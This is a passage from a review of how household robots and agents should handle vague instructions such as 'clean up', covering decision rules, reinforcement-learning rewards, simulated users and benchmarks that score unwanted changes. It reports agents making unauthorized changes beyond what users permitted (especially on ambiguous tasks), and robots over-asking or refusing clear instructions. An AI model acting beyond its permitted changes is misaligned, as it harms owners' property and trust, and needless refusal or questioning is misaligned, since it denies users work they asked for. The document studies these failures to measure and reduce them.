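The rule depends on the accuracy of its four probabilities. CATWAY estimates them by querying the language model eleven times. In ten of these queries, the model selects one condition, which counts as a vote for it. In the eleventh, the model rates ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1.

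A vote alone works badly because the ten answers are usually unanimous. Turning votes into probabilities requires some allowance for the conditions that got none:

probability of a condition = (its votes + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

If ν is 0.5 and all ten votes are "clear", the instruction is clear with probability 0.875, and each other condition has a probability of about 0.042. The right-hand side of the test is then 25 × 0.042, or about 1.04, so the robot asks even though the vote was unanimous. If ν is 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.24 and the robot acts. With a unanimous vote, the robot switches from acting to asking as ν rises past 5/12. In two of the six model setups that Derner tried, the value of ν that best fitted the training data was just above 5/12, and a robot relying on the vote carried out none of the clear instructions.

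CATWAY combines the vote with the ratings by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories:

probability of condition c = exp(w_c · φ + b_c) / (the sum of the same expression over all four conditions)

φ is a list of seven numbers, made up of the logarithms of the four vote probabilities and the three ratings. The weights w_c and the constant b_c come from 432 household instructions with known conditions. If all ten votes say "clear" but the model rates ambiguity at 0.7, the regression can lower the probability that the instruction is clear, and the robot may ask.

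### How well it worked

Derner tested three small current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Derner fitted the method on household instructions, then applied it unchanged to 441 new household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 navigation instructions written by another team. The table gives the average loss per instruction, where 1 is the penalty for asking about a clear instruction.

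| Method | Model answers | Household | Factory and delivery | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule based on KnowNo | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the penalties | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model writes a plan and acts on it | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Prompt: execute, ask or refuse? | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY was significantly better than the three one-answer methods with every model setup (18 of 18 comparisons). Outside the home, it was significantly better in 9 of 18 and 10 of 18 comparisons. There, it was clearly better than the prompt that states the penalties with only two of the six setups, and the conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY. Some of the household advantage must come from the 432 labeled examples, which the prompts didn't have. Derner chose the method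 from 120 variants using a rule applied only to the training data, but defined both the variants and the rule after seeing test results.

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any setup. It refused almost all of them immediately, and never carried one out after a scripted person replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The simpler methods rarely carried out unsafe instructions either. The prompt that states the penalties led to four unsafe actions in 852 first decisions, a difference from CATWAY that could be due to chance. Most of CATWAY's lower loss therefore came from avoiding less dangerous mistakes.

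CATWAY's caution also made it carry out fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It questioned or refused the rest. Under the penalties Derner chose, the added caution is worth this loss, but the owner might disagree. Derner set those penalties as a stated preference, without consulting users.

### When either mug will do

While preparing the household test, Derner left out 55 pairs of AmbiK instructions that involved a choice between interchangeable kitchen items, such as containers that differ only in material or size. AmbiK classifies all of these as matters of preference that call for a question. Derner judged the ambiguous versions without seeing the intended answers, and would have carried out 45, asked about nine and declined one.

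This is one person's judgement, and other people may care more about their mugs, but it casts doubt on the idea that a robot should ask whenever an instruction has more than one reading. The decision should depend on how much worse the wrong reading would be. Suppose a question bothers the owner by 1 unit, and so does getting the wrong mug. If the robot has a 50% chance of picking the mug the owner prefers, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, which is better than asking. If the robot is instead choosing which of two receipts to throw away, and the wrong choice has a loss of 100, the expected loss from guessing is 50, so it should ask.

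CATWAY's loss matrix can't represent this difference. It gives a penalty of 5 for acting on any ambiguous instruction and none for asking about one, so a robot that recognized that the two mugs made an instruction ambiguous would always ask. Leaving out the 55 pairs also made the test easier, because it removed many of the cases in which a robot is most likely to ask a pointless question. In a separate calculation, Derner penalized every question, including the justified ones, and CATWAY still beat the three one-answer methods overall, but the penalty for a wrong guess was still the same for every object.

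### From "which mug?" to "clean up"

In most of these tests, the unclear part of the instruction is which object or place the person means. AmbiK allows only one correct reading of each ambiguous instruction, and Ivanova and colleagues leave out requests like "bring me something sweet", which several different objects would satisfy. "Clean up" differs even more from the test instructions, because it covers many objects and the owner may not have decided what the job includes.

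CATWAY would probably classify "clean up" as ambiguous and ask for clarification. In the tests, its question was always "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?", and a script answered with a clear version of the instruction. A real owner may answer "just tidy the desk", which is just as vague. Derner acknowledges that real replies can be partial, wrong or ambiguous, but the tests stop after one exchange.

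A robot could instead split the job into an instruction for each object, such as "throw away the receipt", and check each one. With one receipt on the desk and a bin nearby, that instruction is clear, feasible and safe, so CATWAY would have good reason to carry it out. None of the four conditions covers an action that the robot came up with itself and that the owner would regret.

The loss matrix could include a fifth condition, "unwanted", with a penalty as high as the one for a lost receipt in the earlier calculation. To estimate its probability, the regression would need examples of things people did and didn't want to throw away, but neither AmbiK nor Derner's household set labels objects in that way. A written list that describes an object only as "a till receipt" also gives the model very little information, since it omits the shop, the date and the kettle box beside the receipt.

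## Training robots to ask questions in simulated homes

CATWAY adds a decision rule to an existing language model. Another approach trains the model itself to ask questions by having it practice many tasks and rewarding it when its questions lead to the right result. Telling a model the penalty for asking may not be enough. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) gave open vision-language models explicit penalties for acting, asking and making mistakes, and a fourfold change in the penalty for asking did not change how often they asked. Training a model to ask takes millions of steps, so researchers use simulated homes and users.

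### Ask-to-Act

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a rearrangement task called Ask-to-Act. A user tells the robot to "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups and the user wants a particular one. The cups may differ in color, location, size or a combination of these. The robot starts in an unfamiliar room and sees only what its camera shows, so it has to find the cups before it can ask a sensible question.

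The robot can ask three kinds of yes-or-no question, such as "Is it the red cup?", "Is it on the kitchen counter?" and "Is it the small one?" A language model plays the user. It is told which cup is the right one and generates the answers in advance, which keeps training fast.

At each step, a single small model, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, reads the instruction, the robot's past camera images and actions, and any answers so far. It then writes either a question or the name of one of 116 skills, such as "pick apple". The simulator carries out the skill, so the model doesn't have to learn how to grip objects.

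Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning for 50 million steps. Another language model, Llama 3, read a full description of each scene and listed the subgoals and the sequences of questions that would identify the right object. The program used these lists to award points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task | +10 |
| Completing a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup | +2.5 |
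| Asking useful questions | +1 in total, split equally among the questions needed |
| Each question over the budget | −0.05 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

The question budget is normally the smallest number of questions that can resolve the ambiguity. If a task needs three questions and the robot asks eight, including the three useful ones, it gains 1 point for those three and loses 0.25 for the other five. That penalty is very small compared with the 10 points for finishing the task. Even with the step penalty and the delay to later rewards, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by two percentage points.

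### Success rates and question counts

The researchers tested the robot in 20 homes it had not trained in. Some tasks were of a kind it had trained on, and others needed more questions than any training task, for example because the robot had to distinguish three or four objects instead of two. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the number of questions as a multiple of the minimum.

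| Method | Familiar tasks, new homes | New tasks, new homes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a complete written description of the home, plus examples | 96.2% (2.3) | 94.7% (1.9) |
| GPT-4o with a written description of what it has seen so far, plus examples | 61.8% (3.2) | 49.2% (2.2) |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% (1.9) | 19.8% (1.1) |
| Small model trained to imitate about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% (1.5) | 34.1% (0.8) |
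| Small model trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% (2.6) | 65.2% (2.5) |

Reinforcement learning gave by far the best results for a robot that had to explore with a camera. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so a current model might do much better from images alone. Asking seems to have been the easier part of the task, since GPT-4o nearly always succeeded when it had examples and already knew where everything was (first row).

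The trained robot also asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed. Ramrakhya and colleagues use a second score that gives less credit for a success when the robot asks too many or too few questions. On the new tasks, the trained robot scored 32.4 on it, almost the same as the 32.2 for GPT-4o with a partial written description. The trained robot succeeded more often on these tasks but asked many unnecessary questions, as one would expect given the small penalty for asking during training.

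The researchers also trained robots with larger question budgets, up to four questions above the minimum. Success rates rose with the budget, and so did the share of unnecessary questions. Each budget required a separately trained robot, so an owner who wanted fewer questions couldn't change a number to get them, as they could with CATWAY's loss matrix.

A robot that could not ask questions succeeded in 33.7% of the familiar tasks, about the same as picking a cup at random (37.3%). A robot rewarded only for final success never asked and never succeeded. With rewards for subgoals but none for useful questions, the robot asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded only 34.9% of the time. It had learned to ask questions but not which ones would help, so the reward for useful questions was essential here.

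### Imitation or reward

The poor result for imitation may have more to do with searching a home than with asking questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests asking without the search, in a text-only game where an assistant gets a list of items and has to work out which one a shopper means. The assistant scores 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. After learning to imitate a near-perfect questioner, it averaged 0.938 points. The best reinforcement-learning method averaged 0.940, and two standard ones did worse than imitation.

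Imitation training still penalizes a needless question and a wrong answer equally, as departures from the example, so a tidying robot's behavior doesn't depend on the consequences of either mistake.

The best method in the shopping game learned to keep asking as long as more than one item remained possible. This rule is correct under the game's reward because, with two items left, a guess scores 0 on average, while one question followed by the right answer scores 0.9. But a robot with this rule would also ask which of two mugs to bring when the owner is happy with either.

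*ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) penalizes questions much more heavily. Its robot looks for one object among several similar ones. The penalty is 0.5 for the first question, 0.6 for the second, and so on, compared with 0.01 for checking its memory and 1 per unit of distance moved. To mimic fatigue, the simulated user also gives fewer useful answers as the robot asks more questions.

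Reinforcement learning with these costs raised the success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, but cut the average cost of a successful search from 2.3 to 1.6. The Ask-to-Act method, adapted to this test, succeeded 44.0% of the time at an average cost of 3.1. Without asking questions, the robot succeeded 10.5% of the time.

These penalties may be too high for the reward. Success earns 1 point and failure loses 0.1, so a successful search with 1.6 points in penalties scores −0.6, which is worse than giving up immediately. The training also discouraged the model from moving far from its supervised starting point, which may be why it kept trying.

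### Joining dialogue to movement

Ask-to-Act leaves the movements to the simulator. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, trained a system that holds the conversation and also controls a real robot arm. It has a planner, which is a small vision-language model, and a separate network that produces the movements. Training has two stages:

1. The planner learns from 1,150 written dialogues, each with an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and a clear final instruction. It also learns to produce markers that indicate whether the instruction is ambiguous or clear and whether to act or refuse.
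2. The researchers freeze the planner, so that its internal numbers can no longer change. They then train the movement network and a connecting part, called an adapter, on 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm.

The planner has to be frozen during the second stage, or it loses what it learned in the first. When Lin and colleagues left even part of it unfrozen, it could no longer resolve ambiguous instructions, and the robot failed every pick-and-place trial. With the planner frozen, the robot succeeded in 93% of the same trials.

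The adapter makes the planner's output usable by the movement network. It multiplies each number in the list that represents the clear instruction by one value and adds another, computing both values from the camera image. A simpler connection that averaged the planner's output gave the movement network almost identical inputs for "put the apple on the plate" and "put the peach on the plate", and the robot failed every trial.

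Across 11 tasks with 20 trials each, the full system identified the right object and completed the movement 82.7% of the time. A strong vision-language-action model, π0, succeeded 79.1% of the time when it received the clear instruction from the start. Asking questions therefore did little or no harm to the robot's movements. But the dialogues and the tests covered the same four kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and pouring water, and each had one correct target, so the robot never had to decide whether an object should be moved at all.

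### When a new instruction arrives

People often add requests while a home robot is busy. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by prompting a language model to ask questions instead of training one to do so. The system first checks whether the new instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and includes a location. If not, it asks a question and offers a short list of possible meanings. Once the instruction is clear, the system adds it to the current job, queues it, or interrupts the job.

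For example, the robot should add "Give the desk a wipe too while you're dusting" to its current job because it is already at the desk. It should leave a request to wipe the stove until later, but stop whatever it is doing for "The bathtub is overflowing - turn off the tap now!" The researchers' written test has 120 such situations. In 21 of them, including "Clean up the mess when you can" and "Throw away the broken umbrella", the robot should ask a question.

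With an 8-billion-parameter language model, CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of the situations, compared with 59.2% when the same model chose directly. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91.6% and 87.5%, so CIRRA's extra structure helped much less. Most of the smaller system's mistakes led it to ask a question rather than take a wrong action.

Like CATWAY, CIRRA would probably carry out a clear instruction such as "throw away the receipt on the study desk" without checking whether the owner might regret it.

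The system also labels each skill by whether the robot can stop at once, only at the next safe point, or only at the end. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot, it always interrupted skills at the correct moment, although these trials did not include clarification questions. The same labels could help with discarding. If the robot always paused before dropping something in the bin, the owner would have a last chance to say "wait, I need that".

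### A reward for tidying

The rewards in these studies assume that the robot has one correct object to find. For tidying, the reward would need to count what happens to everything in the room:

reward = useful tidying − u × (unwanted reversible changes) − L × (unwanted irreversible changes) − q × (questions)

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any of the studies. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for binning a piece of rubbish and 0.5 for putting it in a tray, since somebody still has to throw it away. Putting a wanted paper in the tray loses 1 point (u = 1), binning one loses 100 (L = 100), and each question loses 0.6 (q = 0.6). The owner always answers correctly, and the robot then bins the rubbish and leaves wanted papers where they are. If p is the probability that a paper is rubbish, the average scores are

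bin: p − L × (1 − p)

tray: 0.5p − (1 − p)

ask: p − q

leave: 0

The table shows what a robot would learn to do with four papers, and what its total score would be if the penalties that match the owner's wishes are 100 and 0.6.

| Penalties in training | Sweet wrapper, p = 0.999 | Receipt, p = 0.9 | Loose note, p = 0.7 | Child's drawing, p = 0.2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, q = 0.6 | Bin | Tray | Ask | Leave | 1.35 |
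| L = 100, q = 0.05 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | 0.40 |
| L = 5, q = 0.6 | Bin | Bin | Ask | Leave | −8.10 |

With the low penalty for questions, the same size as in Ask-to-Act, the robot asks the owner about every paper, including the sweet wrapper. With the low penalty for irreversible mistakes, it guesses that receipts are rubbish and throws away one wanted receipt in ten.

Guessing looks far worse than pestering here, but a fixed penalty per question understates how annoying repeated questions are. If the penalty rises by 20% of its base value with each question, as in Zhou and colleagues' reward, the four questions lose the robot 3.12 points instead of 2.4. The pestering robot then scores −0.32, which is worse than leaving all four papers alone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty that is highest just after the previous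 question and falls with time, which would encourage a tidying robot to space out its questions.

A large penalty also makes training harder. A robot that starts by trying actions at random will throw away many wanted papers, so it may learn to leave everything alone before it discovers that asking helps, much as the SafeLife robot did almost nothing under a heavy penalty. Ramrakhya and colleagues' bonus for useful questions could prevent this, but in tidying it might also reward the robot for asking about things it should leave alone. Phasing out the bonus after early training might help.

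The hardest part is deciding which changes are unwanted. Llama 3 could judge whether a question would identify the green cup because it had access to the answer. It doesn't have access to whether a real person wants to keep a receipt, so a robot trained on its judgements would learn what a language model predicts a typical owner would want. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect rewards written by language models to be less accurate in less restricted tasks, and say that researchers still need to find out how accurate the rewards must be.

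### Users who always answer

The simulated user in Ask-to-Act answers immediately and truthfully, and never gets annoyed. A real owner may be out for the afternoon, so the robot also needs to learn to set an object aside and keep tidying while it waits for an answer.

Wrong answers matter even more when the robot is about to throw something away. Pathak and Krishna used a simulated person who gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. Suppose an owner like this says that the loose note is rubbish. The probability that the note is wanted after all is

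0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.026

With the penalties above, the robot should bin a paper only if it is at least 99.5% sure. Here it is about 97.4% sure, so it should put the note in the tray even after the owner has said to throw it away. A robot that trained only with truthful users would have no reason to learn this.

Using a language model to play the user can also make a task too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customers are more uniformly polite than real ones and more forthcoming with specific information. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite phrases such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, about twice the human rate. Both studies used conversations with software agents, but a robot that had practiced on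 such users could also have trouble with an owner who just says "the usual place".

Developers can deliberately build simulated users who are less helpful. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator for customer-support conversations to reproduce 13 kinds of realistic behavior, including changing requirements partway through and not cooperating with clarification questions. A household version would need records of how people respond to a robot's questions at home, including the questions they ignore.

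## Scoring tidying in simulated homes, including unwanted changes

Early tests of tidying robots used the rearrangement task, in which the robot learns how the room should look and moves objects until the room matches. The target layout covers every object, so a program can easily detect unwanted changes.

Two projects in 2022 did not give the robot a target layout. *Housekeep*, by Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, had a simulated robot find misplaced objects by itself, and compared its placements with people's views on where such objects belong. *TIDEE*, by Sarch, Fang and colleagues, trained a system to spot objects that looked out of place and find somewhere plausible for them. Both tasks are much closer to "clean up", but without a target layout it is harder to tell which changes are wrong.

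### Rebuilding a real room

*RobotAgentBench*, from October 2026, is one of the most demanding current tests. The researchers photographed and measured a room in a real home, then had a coding agent find or build 3D models of its contents while people checked the result. They varied the floor plan and furniture to make 50 layouts. The simulated robot is modelled on the AgiBot G1, a real robot with two arms, wheels and three cameras.

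In the "tidy the room" scenario, belongings and waste are lying around, and the coffee table may have stains. The robot receives a general request and a household memory of storage places and waste rules, but no task list. In one example, it should put away a book, a cap, a remote control, a notebook, a wallet and a glasses case, throw out a used cup and recycle an empty can.

The researchers compared movement policies, such as vision-language-action models, with coding agents, which write and run programs to control the robot.

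| System | Progress on tidying |
|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5, a movement policy | 0.7% |
| OpenWAM-Alpha, a movement policy | 1.6% |
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Argon | 6.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 9.5% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 17.4% |
| Codex, with InternVLA-A1.5 as an extra tool | 17.6% |
| Codex, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 20.7% |

Progress is the share of available points that the robot earns, and it earns some just for touching or lifting the right object. A score of 20.7% therefore doesn't mean that it put away a fifth of the objects.

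Across all four household scenarios, 82.1% of the problems the researchers identified in the coding agents' runs were movements the robot could not make or did not complete. The agents often chose sensible tasks but then got stuck retrying one of them. In a separate test, the robot only had to touch the one object that fitted a description, such as the only recyclable item on the table. Antigravity CLI chose correctly 80.0% of the time, although it had one of the lowest tidying scores among the agents.

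The researchers also ran three of the systems on the physical robot and in matching simulated scenes, with 30 attempts at each task or scenario. Codex's average progress in the open-ended scenarios fell from 8.7% in simulation to 6.0% in the real room. InternVLA-A1.5 fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, and OpenWAM-Alpha from 2.4% to zero. These figures combine tidying with preparing dinner, hosting guests and getting ready to leave, so they don't measure real-world tidying on its own. They suggest that the scenarios are somewhat easier in simulation, but that simulation can still show which of the three systems is strongest.

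### What the robot loses points for

The scoring appendix of *RobotAgentBench* describes a penalty for robots that undo their own work. If the robot puts the book on the right table and later knocks it off, it can lose the points for placing it.

The protection doesn't clearly extend to the rest of the room. The task description requires the robot to leave correctly placed objects undisturbed, but the published scoring rules list no deduction for moving them. Under those rules, a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the wallet would score the same as one that goes around it, as in the original vase problem.

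Throwing away the wrong thing may even raise the score. A robot that drops the wallet in the bin misses the points for placing it correctly, but it could still earn points for reaching and lifting it. A robot that leaves the wallet on the sofa earns no points for any of these steps.

The robot also cannot ask the owner, because its commands only control its movements. A run ends after 120 simulated seconds without new points, which discourages long pauses to look more closely.

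Another of the benchmark's tests has a better safeguard. The robot has to find and touch the N objects that need attention, but it may touch at most N + 2 different objects, so it can't get a high score by touching everything in the room. A similar limit on needless handling would improve the tidying scenario.

These gaps matter little while robots make so little progress, since a robot that can barely grasp objects rarely throws away something it should keep, such as a wallet. The gaps will matter more as robots improve, especially if developers use the same score to train robots.

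### A resident who puts things back

A benchmark can also include someone who reacts to the robot. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied robots that move things without being asked, for example by putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. Their simulated residents follow routines from an existing dataset covering three households over several weeks.

If the robot makes a move that doesn't match what the resident was about to do with the object, a language model chooses the resident's response:

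- Allow: leave the object where the robot put it.
- Undo: put it back.
- Redirect: carry it to where the resident needs it next.

The researchers then compare the day with the same routine without a robot. "Net saved" is the number of moves the robot spared the resident minus the number of undos, as a percentage of the moves in the original routine. "Altered" is the percentage of those original moves that became harder because the object was not where the resident expected it.

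The researchers tested their method, GAP, along with two earlier methods and a plain language model. They also ran tests with a simpler resident who never undoes anything and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them.

| Method | Net saved, resident who reacts | Altered, resident who reacts | Net saved, resident who never undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
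| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |

STREAK and the plain language model appear to save about a fifth of the work when the resident never undoes anything, but they create far more work than they save when the resident undoes unwanted moves. For every 100 moves in the original routine, that resident had to undo at least 160 of STREAK's. A benchmark in which the resident can't object may therefore make a robot that adds work look helpful.

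Researchers can use the undo rate to measure unwanted change because putting an object back is an objection they can count. They don't need to list every forbidden change in advance, and they could use the same measure in a real home.

Patel and Chernova don't report undos separately, though. A net saving of 18% could come from sparing the resident 20 of every 100 moves and causing 2 undos, or from sparing 40 and causing 22, which would be much more irritating to live with.

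The count also depends on how the simulated resident decides which moves to undo. The language model simulating the resident has instructions to minimize effort, and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would do harm, such as letting food spoil, or if the resident has no foreseeable use for the object. Someone who merely dislikes finding a book on a different shelf might therefore leave it there, and the count would not include the objection.

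The most serious limit is that people can undo only reversible changes that they notice, so a receipt that has gone out with the rubbish isn't counted.

GAP shows why reversible and irreversible moves need separate treatment. It considers any move it gives more than a 10% probability, and adjusts how early it acts so that the resident reverses or overrides about one move in three. That risk is reasonable when moving a cereal bowl, but one sample day in the routines includes putting a doughnut in the rubbish bag, which a robot shouldn't do on a 10% guess.

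### Damage during ordinary tasks

Comparing the room before and after a task can miss damage done in between. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. The final scene looks fine, but the apple has already touched the dirt. *IS-Bench* therefore checks each safety rule just before or after the step that makes it relevant, across 161 simulated household scenarios.

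A few of the rules concern property. A robot should remove fragile objects before wiping a surface, put heavy or fragile things down low, and turn off the tap after use. The simulator can't check others, such as handling glass gently or drying a wooden worktop, so the researchers only tested whether a model mentioned these dangers beforehand.

With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% without breaking a rule. It took 16.7% of the precautions required before a risky step and 81.5% of those required afterwards. On the example desk, this would be like turning off the tap after washing the mug but forgetting to move the Lego car before wiping. When GPT-4o was prompted to list the risks first, the share of tasks it completed fell to 53.8%, while the share it completed without breaking a rule stayed at 33.8%.

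These figures show that a robot can finish an ordinary job and still do something wrong along the way, but they don't measure how often robots damage property. The rules came from a prompt about dangers to people, so most of them concern fire, electricity, food and similar risks. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot a robot's dangerous actions in 438 generated or simulated videos. It grades one category, damage to the home, by repair cost: under 100 yuan, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and more than 10,000. A tidying benchmark could use similar grades so that a broken mug counts for less than a flooded floor. But repair cost is a poor guide to the loss of something cheap but irreplaceable, such as a child's drawing.

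The test results are also a reason not to rely on a model to score tidying from video. GPT-5.1 missed the danger in 29.2% of the videos and warned too early in another 37.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B warned only after the damage had happened in 12.0% of the videos showing damage to the home. In a simulator, a program can read most changes directly.

### Unauthorized changes by office agents

The closest direct measurement of unwanted changes comes from office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a list of changes the user authorized. After each run, a program repeats the agent's changes on a copy of the original data, checks whether the goal was met, and separately looks for any change that isn't on the list. The only unlisted change allowed automatically is marking a message as read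 when the agent has also dealt with it in some other way.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested replied correctly but also added a comment to a related support ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have given them full marks.

Across all eleven models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask before changing anything. Those tasks have no goal to fulfil, so the program counts the goal as met. On the 156 tasks that weren't ambiguous, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. This is the better estimate of how often an agent does its job but also makes a change it shouldn't.

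In runs with ambiguous tasks, the agents changed something without asking 38.8% of the time, even though they had been instructed to ask. The overall rate in the other tasks was 8.4%. This is the more worrying comparison for a tidying robot, because "clean up" is much more ambiguous than a request to forward one of two similar e-mails.

A model's success rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. These models are older than the current leaders, so the exact rates may be out of date.

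The benchmark also checks for needless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized changes but asked needless questions most often, on 17.3% of the clear tasks.

In a further test, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the office or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52–71%, and the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of the drop in goals met occurs because nobody in the test answers the agent's questions, so the task stays unfinished. Having the agent list its intended changes first lowered the share of goals met by just 2 to 7 points, but clearly reduced unauthorized changes for only one of the three models.

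Even in an office, people don't always agree about what a request permits. Three people judged whether 106 of the possible changes were permitted, without knowing how the program had classified them. For 28 changes, neither yes nor no got a majority. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 92.3% of the time. People would probably disagree more about a shared home, where nobody writes down what a helper may touch.

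### What a tidying benchmark should record

A tidying benchmark could use the same basic calculation as SABench:

unwanted changes = changes the robot caused, except those the owner permits

This requires several records that current household tests lack or only partly keep:

- **The full state of the home before and after.** This should cover every object, including those that have nothing to do with the task. The state needs enough detail to distinguish a kettle receipt from other paper and a full mug from an empty one.
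- **A matching run in which the robot does nothing.** This provides the inaction baseline, as in SafeLife's side-effect score.
- **The permitted changes for each object.** These should come from the people who own the objects, before the robot starts. There may be several acceptable results, and if two residents disagree, the benchmark should keep both answers.
- **Irreversible losses.** The simulation needs a moment when the rubbish leaves the home, since until then a binned receipt is only in an odd place. It should also record breakage and spills when they happen, in case the robot cleans up the evidence.
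- **Every question and its answer.** The record should include whether the answer changed what the robot did, so that useful questions don't look the same as pointless ones.

The permitted changes are the hardest to collect. In APOR, a language model writes them. Researchers could instead ask people about the objects on their own desks and rebuild those desks in simulation. This would be slow, but each set of answers could be reused for thousands of runs.

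### Scoring the desk

Suppose the owner of the example desk has finished the banana and the coffee, plans to use the receipt to return a kettle, and keeps the Lego car on display. The benchmark stores these facts, but the robot doesn't have them.

| Object | Result the owner wants | Also permitted | Irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-eaten banana | In the bin | On a plate or in the fridge | None |
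| Unopened can | No particular result | On the desk or in the fridge | Thrown away |
| Lego car | Left in place | Dusted where it stands | Thrown away or broken |
| Till receipt | In the paper tray | Left on the desk | Thrown away |
| Mug with coffee | Washed and in the kitchen | In the kitchen, unwashed | Thrown away or broken |

The owner therefore wants three changes, to the banana, the receipt and the mug. Five imaginary robots could handle the desk as follows:

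- The sweeping robot puts everything in the bin.
- The idle robot does nothing.
- The hasty robot bins the banana and the receipt, puts the can in the fridge and the car on a shelf, and washes the mug.
- The careful robot asks whether the owner has finished with the banana and the coffee. It then bins the banana, washes the mug, puts the receipt in the tray and the can in the fridge, and leaves the car alone.
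- The pestering robot does the same as the careful one, but asks about all five objects.

The rubbish goes out before the owner returns.

| Robot | Objects off the desk | Wanted changes made | Unwanted, reversible | Irreversible losses | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
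| Pestering | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Scoring robots on how much bare surface they leave would again reward the sweeping robot. Counting only the changes the owner undoes would be just as misleading. The owner can put the Lego car back after the hasty robot moves it, but has nothing to put back after the sweeping robot, so the sweeping robot would get the same perfect undo score as the careful one.

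If the owner's priorities are known, the columns can be combined into one score. Suppose each wanted change earns 1 point and the penalties are the same as in the earlier training example, with 1 point lost for an unwanted reversible change, 100 for an irreversible loss and 0.6 for a question. The careful robot then scores 1.8, the pestering and idle robots both score 0, and the hasty robot scores −99.

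A penalty of 100 is far too high for a can of drink, however, and may be too low for the Lego car. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the separate counts and name the lost objects, so that readers can apply their own weights.

They should also run many more trials than usual. *RobotAgentBench* used 30 for each scenario. If a robot caused no irreversible loss in 30 independent runs, its true loss rate could be as high as about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a loss, which is practical in simulation but very slow with a physical robot.

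## Trials with physical robots and use in customers' homes

Physical robots are slow to test, so most published trials are small, and many check only whether the robot can complete a movement. TidyBot's robot, for example, handled 240 objects but never had to leave one alone. Robots have now begun cleaning customers' homes, where a mistake can ruin or lose someone's belongings. For now, a remote operator usually steers them and makes the difficult choices.

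### A desk cleared by written rules

The desk-clearing robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* runs on Thea, a system in which a vision-language model chooses one action at a time from a list of tools, such as grasping an object, dropping it in a bin or sending the user a message. The robot started clearing the desk without an instruction from anyone, when a monitoring tool detected that the desk was unoccupied but still had objects on it.

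The model then opened a page of rules about what to remove from a desk and what to keep. It classified an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish. Everything else had to stay, including any object whose state was uncertain.

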